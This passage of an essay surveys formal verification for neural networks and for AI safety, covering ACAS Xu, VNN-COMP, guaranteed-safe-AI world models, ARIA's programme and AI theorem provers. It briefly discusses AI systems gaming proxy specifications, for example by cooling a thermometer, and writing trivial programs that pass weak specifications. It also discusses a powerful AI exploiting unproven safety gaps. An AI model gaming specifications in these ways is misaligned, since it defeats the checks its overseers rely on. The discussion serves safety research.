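Random testing is a poor substitute even when nobody is attacking the system. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion cases. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, whereas a search for the worst case might find one directly. For example, engineers building an image network for an aircraft could set ε to match the camera's measured noise, and the proof would then rule out errors from that noise. This ε would be an environment assumption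 that they could check against the camera.

People may read more into such a proof than it establishes. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can themselves create security risks.

### Properties of a collision-avoidance system

Specifications are easier to write when a network's inputs are physical quantities. *Reluplex* (2017) describes verifying networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its developers had stored the advice in a table of over 2 gigabytes. That size raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers, so they explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that take up less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network's five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft.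 The five outputs are scores for a strong or weak turn to either side and for "clear of conflict", which means that no turn is needed. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

An engineer can state requirements for these inputs without collecting examples. For example, if the other aircraft is directly ahead, within certain ranges of distance and speed, the network must never advise "clear of conflict". If the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left, the network must advise a strong right turn. Each requirement has a precondition and a postcondition, like Hoare's, and covers a whole region of possible encounters instead of a small ball around a recorded one. Anyone who knows about aircraft can read these requirements and object to any that seem wrong.

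One of the ten properties the researchers checked was too strict. It required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower, and the solver found counterexamples for 35 networks. The researchers report that this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased toward repeating their previous advice, even when the other aircraft is far away. A proof-only AI would have returned the same counterexamples but could not have dismissed them. Together, the ten properties are also too loose to specify the whole system, because they don't determine the right advice for most encounters. Like the wheel sensors at Warsaw, the aircraft's sensors must also report distance and speed correctly for the proofs to apply to a real flight.

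Other networks with meaningful inputs allow similar requirements. Seshia and colleagues suggest that a network should not reject one loan applicant and accept another who earns less but is otherwise identical. For networks that manage computer systems, such as those that choose the quality of a video stream, *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) proposes deriving specifications from reference algorithms for the same task. The paper describes the quality and relevance of expert-written specifications for such networks as unclear. Its own method depends on the reference algorithms being good guides to what the network should do.

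### Alternatives for images

For images, one alternative is to replace the ball with the changes that people expect a network to ignore. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, proves robustness to small rotations, shifts, shearing and changes of scale, which covers the shifted digit. This kind of robustness is much harder to prove, according to *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024), because pixel values change in a highly nonlinear way as an image turns.

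Somebody still has to decide which changes preserve an image's meaning. A 6 rotated by a few degrees is still a 6, but rotating it by 180 degrees makes it a 9. The proof also relies on a formula for how pixel values change, which may not match what a moving camera records. MetaRoom, a set of test problems for verifiers, calculates camera images from a detailed three-dimensional scan of a room, but the camera movements it covers are tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre. Its specifications give each pixel a separate range of values, so they include many images that no camera movement would produce.

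Seshia and colleagues outline a more general version. A description lists the scene's contents, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians, and a program called a renderer turns it into an image. The network must give similar answers for similar scenes. This brings the specification closer to what people care about, but it adds the renderer and the definition of "similar" to the trusted computing base.

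If nobody can write a formula for a kind of change, a second network can learn it from examples. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trains a generative network on pairs of images, such as clear photographs and corrupted versions of them. The network produces altered images from an original and a short list of numbers. The specification applies the norm ball to those numbers instead of the pixels, and covers every image the network can produce from numbers inside the ball. Somebody still has to choose the ball's size, and a proof doesn't cover changes the network never learned to produce, such as fog.

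A second network can also supply the missing formula. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) considers a driving network f that must slow the car down when a stop sign appears. Its authors train another network, g, to recognise stop signs, and then require, for every image x:

if g(x) = "yes", then f(x) = "decelerate"

The specification allows f to drive on if g misses a sign, and requires f to brake if g detects one that isn't there. A verifier that searches all possible images might also return one that looks like random noise to a person but that g classifies as containing a sign. The paper recommends training the two networks on different data to avoid systematic errors. This reduces shared mistakes, as Dai and colleagues' use of two languages did, but both datasets could still lack signs covered in snow.

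Geng and colleagues take the specification from the network they are verifying. Each neuron in their networks is either active or inactive for a given image, and images of the same digit tend to produce similar patterns. Their program records which neurons are nearly always active, or nearly always inactive, for a digit, and a verifier tries to prove that every image with that pattern receives that digit's label. The verified patterns covered up to 84% of the MNIST test images, while balls around the training images covered none.

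The patterns have a similar trade-off between being too loose and too strict. When the pattern for 0 included only neurons that behaved the same way on every training image of a 0, it matched 967 of the 980 zeros in the test set, but also 20 images of other digits. When it also included neurons that behaved the same way on almost every training image of a 0, it matched just one image of another digit, but only 775 of the zeros.

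Such a pattern has the same weakness as a specification taken from code. If the network consistently misreads a certain style of 7 as a 1, those images may fit its pattern for 1, and the proof will still succeed. Geng and colleagues found a test image that fit the verified pattern for 1 although its label was 7. They suggest that the label may be wrong, which a person can judge only by looking at the image.

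### Verification tools in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, VNN-COMP. Eight teams took part in 2025, with 16 sets of problems in the main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 sets. Each problem consists of a network, a precondition, a postcondition and a time limit. Many of the problems are norm balls around images, but the competition also includes ACAS Xu, learned changes to images, and controllers for power grids and aircraft.

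The leading tools start from the range allowed for each pixel and calculate, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each neuron's value. If the lower bound on the right label's score is above the upper bound on every other label's score, the property holds. The bounds are often too wide to settle the question, so the tools split the problem into cases, such as a certain neuron being active or inactive, and calculate tighter bounds for each.

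α,β-CROWN won in 2026, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Vibecheck came second with 3,108. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers from it. Solvers have also improved greatly on ACAS Xu. In 2017, proving one property for 41 of the networks took more than four days of computing, and the solver ran out of time on the other four. The competition now allows 116 seconds for each pair of network and property.

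Most of the networks are still small. The two vision transformers, a type of network common in current AI systems, have only two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters each. The largest network has 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems used it, and some of those allowed changes to just one pixel.

Ladner and colleagues also give results for networks that researchers trained specifically to make their robustness easy to prove. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and TinyImageNet has 200 categories. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images.

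| Images and ε | Network | Correct on unaltered images | Proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

These figures show the most that a better prover could add. If a proof-only AI proved the network robust in every undecided case in the first row, the share proved robust would rise from 66.0% to 72.6%. For another 10.9% of the images, the network classifies the original correctly but misclassifies some image in the ball, and only a different network could fix that. At 8/255, a perfect prover would add at most 1.3 percentage points.

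A proof-only AI could contribute more by making the results easier to trust. The competition doesn't require tools to supply a proof when they report that a property holds, so the organisers discover a false report mainly when another tool finds a counterexample. One benchmark therefore contains hidden counterexamples that standard searches tend to miss. Ladner and colleagues name checkable proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, and a proof-only AI would produce them routinely.

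Those proofs would also need a model of the machine that runs the network. Many verifiers treat a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round their results. When two labels have almost equal scores, the same network can therefore give different answers on different systems. In 2026 the organisers tested counterexamples with one fixed version of the software that runs the networks, which made their verdicts reproducible. A developer who runs the network on another chip would have to describe that chip's arithmetic to the prover.

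## Specifying safe behaviour for an AI system in the world

An engineer can write that a self-driving car must keep at least a metre away from every pedestrian, even though nobody can write a formula for what a pedestrian looks like in pixels. This requirement concerns what happens in the street, so proving that the car meets it requires a description of the street, including where people may walk and how fast the car brakes. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) is the most developed proposal for such proofs. It divides the work between a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

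### The three parts

| Part | Takes in | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| World model | A state of the world and an action | A set of probability distributions over the next state and what the AI system observes |
| Safety specification | The AI system's policy and the world model | A number from 0 to 1 |
| Verifier | The policy and the world model | That number, or a range for it |

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action, based on what the system has observed and done so far. The number the verifier gives might be the probability that nobody gets hurt. The system has its guarantee if that number falls within limits that people have agreed to accept.

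The world model returns a set of distributions because its writers may not know which one is right. If a pedestrian may cross or wait, and nobody can say how likely each is, the model includes both possibilities and the verifier has to check both. The seL4 team similarly assumed that unmodelled hardware could change in any way.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank versions of each part by how much safety they would provide if they worked. They place world models on levels from 0 to 5. Level 0 has no model, and assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. At level 2, a trained system generates explicit models of cause and effect, and at level 3, experts audit such models in full. Level 4 requires a proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 again has no model, because the specification must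 hold in every possible world. This could work for a sorting routine but not for a car, because in some possible world a pedestrian falls from a bridge onto the car.

Specifications are graded from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7. At level 1, human judges rate the system by intuition, and at level 2 a black-box AI system interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 consists of hand-written formulas for limited properties, such as a minimum distance. Level 4 specifications are written in logic but use trained networks for some concepts, like the network that recognised stop signs for another network's specification. At level 5, AI systems write the parts of the specification and people audit each one. Level 6 is a hand-written specification of a comprehensive safety property, and level 7 would encode everything humans might want in every situation.

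The verifier's scale runs from 0 to 10. The lower levels are different kinds of testing. From level 6, the search for failures would cover every input if it ran forever, and at level 8 people can calculate how much it has left uncovered after a finite time. Level 9 gives a sound upper bound, possibly zero, on the probability of failure, and at level 10 a person can also read the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or higher.

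The verifier's task is the only one that consists of proof, and all it requires is the policy, world model and specification written as formulas. The world model has to come from observation, and people have to decide what the specification should require. A prover could still help with a level 4 world model by showing that a simple description of a machine follows from a more detailed one.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a prover that is close to a proof-only AI. It would interact only with theorem-proving software and could only add to a library of formal facts. They expect its ignorance of the outside world to limit its potential for seeking power. It would know somewhat more than a proof-only AI, because its training would include mathematics and computer science written in ordinary language, which it would learn to formalise. They would count a translated theorem as correct if the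 prover could prove it and it was useful in other proofs, as the original was. This test doesn't work for statements about the world, because a false statement can be very useful in a proof, as the assumption about turning wheels at Warsaw was.

### A bound on overheating

Suppose a computer controls the cooling of a chemical plant whose temperature must not exceed 130°C. Once a minute it reads a thermometer, and if the reading is 120 or more, it runs the cooling for the next minute. The engineers have measured four things:

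- The thermometer is wrong by at most 2 degrees.
- Without cooling, the temperature rises by at most 3 degrees a minute.
- With cooling, it doesn't rise.
- If the cooling has worked so far, the probability that it fails in the next minute is at most one in a million.

The first case assumes that nothing fails. If the true temperature is 122 or more, the reading is at least 120, so the cooling runs and the temperature doesn't rise. If the true temperature is below 122, the cooling may be off, but the temperature can't go above 125 within the minute. A plant that starts at 125 or below therefore stays there. A proof-only AI could find this invariant, and could also work out that, for a thermometer error of s and a maximum rise of r, the plant stays within its limit whenever s + r ≤ 10.

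If we count every cooling failure as overheating, the plant stays within its limit for n minutes with a probability of at least (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the probability of a cooling failure in a minute. With p at one in a million, the chance of overheating is at most 0.14% for a day and 41% for a year. The true chance may be much lower because workers might repair the cooling in time, which the model doesn't include.

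| Term | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature limit | 130°C | Measurement, and a decision about the safety margin |
| Reading that starts the cooling | 120°C | Design decision |
| Starting temperature | At most 125°C | Measurement |
| Thermometer error | At most 2 degrees | Measurement |
| Rise without cooling | At most 3 degrees a minute | Measurement |
| Rise with cooling | None | Measurement |
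| Chance of cooling failure | At most 1 in 1,000,000 a minute | Measurement |
| Highest temperature while cooling works | 125°C | Proof |
| Chance of overheating in a day | At most 0.14% | Proof |
| Acceptable chance in a day | 0.1%, for example | Decision |

With these numbers the plant misses its target, so the engineers might add a second cooling circuit. If the two circuits fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same minute is at most one in a trillion, and the bound for a year falls to about one in two million. This calculation assumes that a failed circuit is working again by the next minute, and that nothing, such as a shared power cable, can disable both. Someone has to inspect the plant to check these assumptions.

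The world model may also be wrong in ways that nobody has thought of, such as ice in a coolant pipe. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same formula to these errors. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification for n steps will do so in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof doesn't supply ε. To show from operating records alone, with 95% confidence, that such surprises happen less than once in a thousand years, engineers would need about 3,000 years of records without one. They could combine records from many plants, but only by assuming that the plants are alike.

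Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend watching, while the system runs, for signs that the world model is wrong, and having a trustworthy backup. If the temperature rose by 4 degrees in a minute, that would indicate that one of the measurements no longer held, and a monitor could shut the plant down. The 5 degrees between 125 and 130 would leave some time for this.

The main controller could be far more complicated than this one. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a neural network with a few billion parameters is much too large for verification tools. That rules out a proof about the network itself, but Dalrymple and colleagues also allow for a verifier that checks only the network's outputs. At the plant, a large network could decide when to run the cooling, while a small verified program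 would turn it on at 120 degrees regardless of what the network chose.

### Hardware that checks proofs

*Provably safe systems*, by the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, proposes building the proof check into machines. Its "provable contracts" are secure devices that allow an action only after checking a proof that it meets a formal specification. Without a valid proof, a drone would not fly, a graphics chip would not run an AI program, and a DNA synthesis machine would not operate. Other contracts would control changes to the rules, for instance by requiring a vote.

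Tegmark and Omohundro divide the production of verified software into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge, writing the specification, generating the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. They want humans to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones, and AI has since advanced quickly at both.

"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" argues that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, and that a powerful AI may find it. The argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, which says that any statement true in every model of some axioms can be proved from those axioms. It works for a computer with a finite number of states and a complete formal description, where either the property has a proof or some run violates it. It doesn't work for the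 plant, because the plant's description may leave out a fact that the proof needs. Without a measurement of the thermometer's error, nobody can prove that the plant stays below 130 degrees, but the plant may still be safe because the real thermometer is accurate.

Some of their proposed specifications are short. They consider it quite easy to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. But a thief who has learned the password would meet that specification, as with Easterbrook's door lock. They also propose AI hardware that works only in permitted places. This hardware would need a positioning device that reports its location correctly, and they list provably reliable sensors among the problems still to solve.

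### Incomplete science and missing data

Critics of both proposals object that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing close to a complete set of symbolic rules that a proof could use. They point to the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the onboard software, but nobody proved that the landing would succeed. The critics cite an analysis that attributes only about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software.

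Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the best current theories of physics are probably completely accurate in certain domains, since effects such as quantum gravity don't matter for today's AI systems. They accept that deriving models of machines from those theories would take immense computation. Even then, somebody would have to measure the particular machine, because how fast the plant heats up depends on what is in the tank and how clean the pipes are.

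A more practical reply is that a proof can use conservative bounds instead of precise predictions. The only chemistry in the plant's proof is the limit of 3 degrees a minute, which a reaction may obey even if nobody can simulate it. Dalrymple and colleagues would treat people similarly, allowing each person a set of possible behaviours. The drawback is that the specification may become impossible to meet. If the world model lets pedestrians do anything, the car can never move, because somebody might jump in front of it.

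Omohundro adds that engineers don't have to verify existing systems, because they can design new ones whose safety is provable. The seL4 group did this when it chose a chip with a cache that it could clear in sections. Engineers can redesign industrial plants, chips and data centres, but not human bodies or the weather, and older systems will remain in use for years.

Critics also point out that a complete set of laws would be no use without data about the starting conditions. They cite a project that produced 1.4 petabytes of data from about a millionth of a human brain. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem, noting that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that physics alone can't supply, so people have to infer those facts from observation and allow for uncertainty. How much this matters depends on what the specification mentions, and for the plant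 the only starting data is a single temperature.

Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the three-part arrangement helps at all. He says that developers have "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because they now have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time asking directly what could go wrong and why. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. Both points apply to the plant. The proof showed the engineers how much thermometer error they could tolerate, but it didn't make the thermometer more accurate.

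Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI systems become able to reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because a dangerous system needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's knowledge might also be in a form that nobody can read. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both interpretable and highly accurate.

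### Screening DNA orders

DNA synthesis machines make genetic material to order, which could include part of a dangerous virus. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro say that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs that are provably safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds says this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". He estimates that roughly 40% of the RNA in humans is still unknown, and a proof would also have to cover quantum chemistry.

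His objection applies equally to the DNA example that Dalrymple and colleagues work out. Their specification would reject any sequence that could help produce a pathogen, a toxic chemical or another harmful substance, and accept sequences with beneficial uses. The world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only that the risk stay below a conservative bound, but somebody would still have to justify that bound for molecules that nobody has studied.

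Defenders reply that a proof could answer a narrower question. Elsewhere in the same paper, Dalrymple and colleagues propose machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. One such specification might be that, for every order x and every sequence p on a list of dangerous ones:

if some stretch of x differs from p in at most k letters, the machine refuses x

A proof-only AI could verify the machine's program against this formula without any information about what DNA is. The formula puts a norm ball around each listed sequence, measuring distance in letters, and has similar faults. It is too loose because it allows a virus that nobody has listed, and because a customer could order a listed sequence in short pieces and join them. It is too strict if it stops a laboratory from making a harmless relative of a listed virus for a vaccine. Biologists have to choose the list and k, and revise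 both as they learn more.

Somebody must also confirm that the machine in the laboratory matches the one the proof describes. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack that used a capacitor hidden in a chip. A rare instruction charged the capacitor, which eventually gave access to the system. They propose tamper detection and hardware that is easier to inspect, but present both as research problems.

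Proving that a system resists attack is usually easier than proving that it harms nothing else. To prove that it resists attack, an engineer has to describe the system and what attackers can do to it. To prove that an AI agent's messages could never damage any server on the internet, somebody would have to describe every server, including its undiscovered bugs. Omohundro therefore concentrates on making infrastructure secure against whatever an AI might try. This protects only the infrastructure that people have rebuilt, and an AI could still act elsewhere.

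### Harm and human intentions

Even if scientists could predict every effect of an action on every person, they would not know from this which effects counted as harm. Dalrymple and colleagues offer a definition as a starting point. It gives each outcome a utility from 0 to 1, and sets a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event causes harm if:

1. it leads to an outcome whose utility is below the default
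2. some alternative event would have led to a better outcome

Suppose the plant makes a medicine, and the controller stops production for a day when it could have run at half speed. Some patients get their medicine late, which lowers the utility from 0.9 to 0.5. If the default is 0.8 because deliveries are normally punctual, the controller has caused harm, but if the default is 0.4 because shortages are common, it hasn't. Someone has to decide whether patients are entitled to expect punctual deliveries, and better thermometers or blood tests can't settle that. The definition also needs one utility for the whole outcome, so somebody has to weigh the patients' interests against those of the workers and neighbours whom the shutdown protected.

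Developers could try to learn the utilities from people's choices, but different utilities can explain the same choices. If a person always chooses A over B, the utilities might be 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.5. If the default is 0.4, giving that person B is harmful in the first case and harmless in the second. Dalrymple and colleagues note that most sources of data leave such ambiguities even with unlimited data.

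Another option is to replace "harm" with something easier to measure that usually accompanies it. A powerful AI system may then find a way to meet the specification and still cause harm. For example, if the specification limits the thermometer's reading instead of the plant's temperature, the system can satisfy it by cooling the thermometer.

Requirements for a chatbot are even harder to write. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful, but Dalrymple and colleagues point out that this would need a reliable way to extract a system's beliefs. People also disagree in borderline cases about whether somebody has been harmed at all.

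Another approach treats what a person wants as hidden information. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a human and an AI system share a goal, but only the human knows what it is, so the system must learn it from the human's behaviour and feedback. A specification could require that the system provably benefit the human. The proof would depend on assumptions about how people's behaviour reveals what they want, and those assumptions fail if a person makes a mistake or hasn't decided what they want.

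Tegmark and Omohundro reply that useful work doesn't have to wait for a definition of harm, because many valuable security properties are easy to specify without one. The limit of 130 degrees is also easy to specify without one. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help with the broader definitions by suggesting specifications, criticising them, and finding cases where two of them differ. A proof-only AI could find such cases, as it could for the two readings of Lahiri's request to remove duplicates. Dalrymple and colleagues say that society should ideally set the acceptable level of risk through collective deliberation.

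### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, has funded work on all three parts. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a £59m programme that Dalrymple launched. Nora Ammann, another of the paper's authors, now directs it, and Dalrymple remains a technical adviser.

So far, the theoretical work on world models has been about languages for writing them. ARIA asked its theory teams to define languages in which people, and later AI systems, can write world models, specifications and proof certificates. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the intended result is a single definition of these languages, about as long as a dissertation. The languages would let engineers express uncertainty about a plant precisely and combine models of its parts, but engineers would still have to measure the plant. In August 2026, ARIA listed 22 theory projects, 15 active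 and seven closed. ARIA says a separate group of six teams is studying how specifications and verification can reflect social values.

The programme has also produced some models of a real industry. A team called SAILS, led by the start-up HASH, studied how AI could make the supply of medicines more reliable. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains, then built a library and mathematical models of the processes involved. The team learned what the models should contain from these interviews, which no prover could have replaced.

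ARIA has changed its plans twice because general AI systems improved faster than it expected. It cancelled a planned £18m award to a non-profit organisation that would have developed the machine learning the programme needed. In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple explained that many of the necessary capabilities now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Vilkinsons (2026), the chief executive of HASH, writes in *Safeguarded AI* that the programme no longer considers specially trained frontier models a prerequisite for using its mathematical tools.

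In the second change, ARIA dropped a planned second round of application projects on systems that combine computers with physical equipment, though the first round will finish. Its revised plan of May 2026 concentrates on a broader set of tools and on cybersecurity. ARIA has since given £22m to eight projects that test whether AI can help to prove real software and hardware secure. Their targets include software that contains AI agents and code that runs on millions of Android devices.

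ARIA says it moved to cybersecurity because the need is urgent, and doesn't mention any difficulty with world models. Energy grids, supply chains and clinical trials remain on its list of possible demonstrations. But the new projects mostly concern programs and chips, whose behaviour engineers already know how to describe formally. They will therefore provide little evidence about whether anyone can specify safe behaviour for an AI system that runs a power grid or a clinical trial.

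## How much proof work a mathematics-only system could remove

ARIA's cybersecurity projects concern programs and chips, which engineers can often describe formally. For such systems, the value of a proof-only AI depends on how much of the total work is proof and how much of that proof the AI can do. Accounts of seL4 give the proof share for one kernel. Since 2025, several groups have measured how much of the proof work AI can do, two of them on seL4's theorems.

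### Theorems from the seL4 proofs

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, trained small language models to write seL4 proofs. They took the human proofs of 26,081 theorems and cut them into 181,887 examples. Each example pairs a proof state, which lists what remains to be proved, with the next step a person took. To prove a new theorem, their system searches as follows:

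1. The model reads the current proof state and suggests 128 next steps.
2. Isabelle tries each step. If it rejects one, a program tries to repair it, for instance by replacing the name of a nonexistent lemma with a real name that has a similar spelling.
3. Other tools look for counterexamples to the new proof states. Nobody can prove a state that has a counterexample, so the program drops it.
4. The search continues from the states the model rates most promising.
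5. If the search fails, Sledgehammer, an Isabelle tool that passes goals to conventional automatic provers, tries to finish the 16 best states.

With a 7-billion-parameter model, the system proved 2,167 theorems, 77.6% of the benchmark, while Sledgehammer alone proved 40.3%. He and colleagues also report that the system cuts expert proof-writing by 79.8%.

Neither figure measures the share of proof labour removed, because most theorems in the benchmark have short proofs. The human proofs of the theorems the system solved total 6,235 lines, only 36.2% of the proof lines in the benchmark. The system solved about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs are longer than ten lines.

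The 79.8% comes from a simulation in which the system received the opening lines of the human proof and had to finish it. If it needed the first 30% of the lines, the researchers counted a saving of 70% for that theorem. They averaged over all theorems, so a one-line proof counted as much as a hundred-line proof. Theorems that the system solved without help account for 77.6 of the 79.8 percentage points, and those it solved only after receiving a human opening account for just 2.2. Even with the first 90% of the human proof, the system failed on 14% of the theorems.

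The share of lines is probably a better guide to working time, though a line can take a minute or a day. Both measures leave out the earlier work of coming up with lemmas and invariants, which the seL4 team had to do to reach its main theorems. He's system received each one as a finished statement.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, tested another 7-billion-parameter model, AutoReal-Prover, on every theorem in ten files, one from each part of the seL4 proofs. It proved 341 of the 660 theorems (52%) with up to 256 attempts at each, and 37% with five.

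The researchers gave AutoReal-Prover a list of the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used, which a proof engineer starting a new proof would not have. On 105 of the theorems, it succeeded 54% of the time with this list and 23% without it, so choosing the right lemmas is a large part of the work. The proofs it found were also short, averaging about two steps each (670 steps for 341 theorems). It proved 13 of the 46 theorems in the part that connects the kernel's design to its C code.

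He and colleagues examined 7.8 million steps that their system tried on theorems it failed to prove. Isabelle rejected 70% of the steps, and in 61% of those rejections the model had cited a lemma, method or constant that did not exist. These errors come from poor knowledge of the proof library, which a stronger prover could overcome without learning the purpose of a kernel.

### Formal specifications with and without descriptions

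If writing a specification and proving a program correct are separate steps, a prover that has the specification should gain little from also reading the request in English. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested this as part of a larger study of "vericoding", its term for generating a program and a proof of its correctness from a formal specification. Nine general language models attempted thousands of tasks. At least one model succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean.

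Bursuc and colleagues repeated the experiment on one group of tasks with an English description added to each specification, and found no statistically significant improvement. The share of tasks that at least one model solved fell from 87.3% to 86.6% in Dafny and from 46.8% to 37.8% in Verus.

This supports the idea that the steps can be separated, but only for small tasks. Most solutions in the benchmark take fewer than 100 lines, and the specifications already contain English names such as *valid_bitstr*. A description of a larger system might suggest an algorithm or an invariant that isn't apparent from the formulas. The score also depended only on meeting the formal specification, so a model could not score higher by noticing that the description differed from it.

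Some specifications probably did differ from their descriptions. The researchers found that about 9% of the specifications in a sample of successful solutions were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations from another language. The models sometimes wrote trivial programs when a weak specification allowed it, like the program that "sorts" by returning the empty list.

A proof-only AI could, in principle, do vericoding too. If it proves constructively that every permitted input has a suitable output, the proof contains a method for computing that output. The method might be far too slow for a kernel unless the specification also limits the running time.

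### AI provers on Rust code

Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, and Aleph, from Logical Intelligence, are AI systems built to write Lean proofs. Aristotle reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and Aleph solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) applied both systems to cryptographic software that produces short proofs that a computation ran correctly.

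In this pipeline, a program translates Rust code into Lean. People then write a specification or take one from a library of formal definitions. People and AI provers divide the proof work.

One function sets how much a problem shrinks in each round of a calculation. If the current size is 10, the final size is 4 and no round may shrink the problem by more than 3, the function returns 3, the smaller of 10 − 4 and 3. (The sizes are base-2 logarithms, so subtracting 3 means dividing by 8.) Aleph proved one theorem stating that the result never exceeds the maximum for a round, and another stating that it never exceeds the difference between the current and final sizes. It also found that the first theorem didn't need one of its assumptions.

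Together, the two theorems do not fully specify the function, because a version that always returned 0 would satisfy both and never shrink anything. Four other theorems about the function still lacked proofs in the public repository when Klaus and colleagues wrote in May 2026.

Klaus and colleagues report Aleph proving only these two theorems, so the evidence about AI provers is thin. They found that the provers handled case distinctions and simple arithmetic well. People still had to find loop invariants, choose library lemmas for algebraic identities, and decide what to assume about code outside the translated program. A better prover could take over the invariants and identities, because Lean can check whether they work. It could not settle the assumptions about outside code, because they depend on what that code does.

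### One specification for a whole class of tasks

Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* reuses one specification across many tasks. The company had AI agents translate all 1,276 statements of *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on formal reasoning about programs, from Rocq to Lean. For each statement, a program generated a theorem saying that the translation means the same as the original, and the agents had to prove it. People therefore had to define a correct translation only once.

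Requiring the original and the translation to be identical would be too strict, because the two languages build their definitions differently. A looser rule would match two types if values can be converted from one to the other and back without loss, but then any two true statements would match, and "1 = 1" would be an acceptable translation of "my compiler is correct". Theorem Labs therefore also required the parts of each statement to correspond. Someone who knew both proof languages could work out this definition without knowing anything about users or machines.

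The agents, which used several general models, never succeeded at translating more than nine dependent statements at once, so the company gave them one statement at a time, with verified translations of the statements it depended on. They completed 97% of the statements without help. A person solved six very hard ones in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest.

Theorem Labs estimates that people would have needed 2.75 person-years, about 350 times as long. Verification accounts for 2.5 of those person-years, based on a median of 2,558 lines of verified code per person-year in earlier projects, including seL4 and CompCert. The company says it applied this rate to the 215,000 lines of proof in lf-lean, but that would give 84 person-years. The published figure is roughly what the rate gives for the textbook's 6,000 lines of statements, and a line of a textbook may be much easier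 to verify than a line of an operating system.

The 15 hours also cover only the six hard statements, not the work of building the program that generates the theorems. If building it had taken six person-months, the saving on this one book would have been between five- and sixfold. The saving would grow with every further book, because people could reuse the same definition.

### Supervision of general agents

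In Philipp's SPARK project, the supervisor gave general directions and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code, contracts or proofs. Two encryption schemes and the SSH prototype took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees. The supervisor spent about six hours on one of the schemes, FrodoKEM. Philipp compares this with similar work by a junior developer, which took about six weeks. The supervisor's time was a fortieth of that, or perhaps a twentieth if we count review and preparing instructions for the agents.

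This is a single comparison, and the proofs for FrodoKEM cover only run-time errors. The agents also wrote the program and its specification, so the saving includes much more than proof labour. In one routine, an agent packed two bits of a message into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of FrodoKEM. The prover accepted the routine, but tests with official values for the larger versions exposed the mistake.

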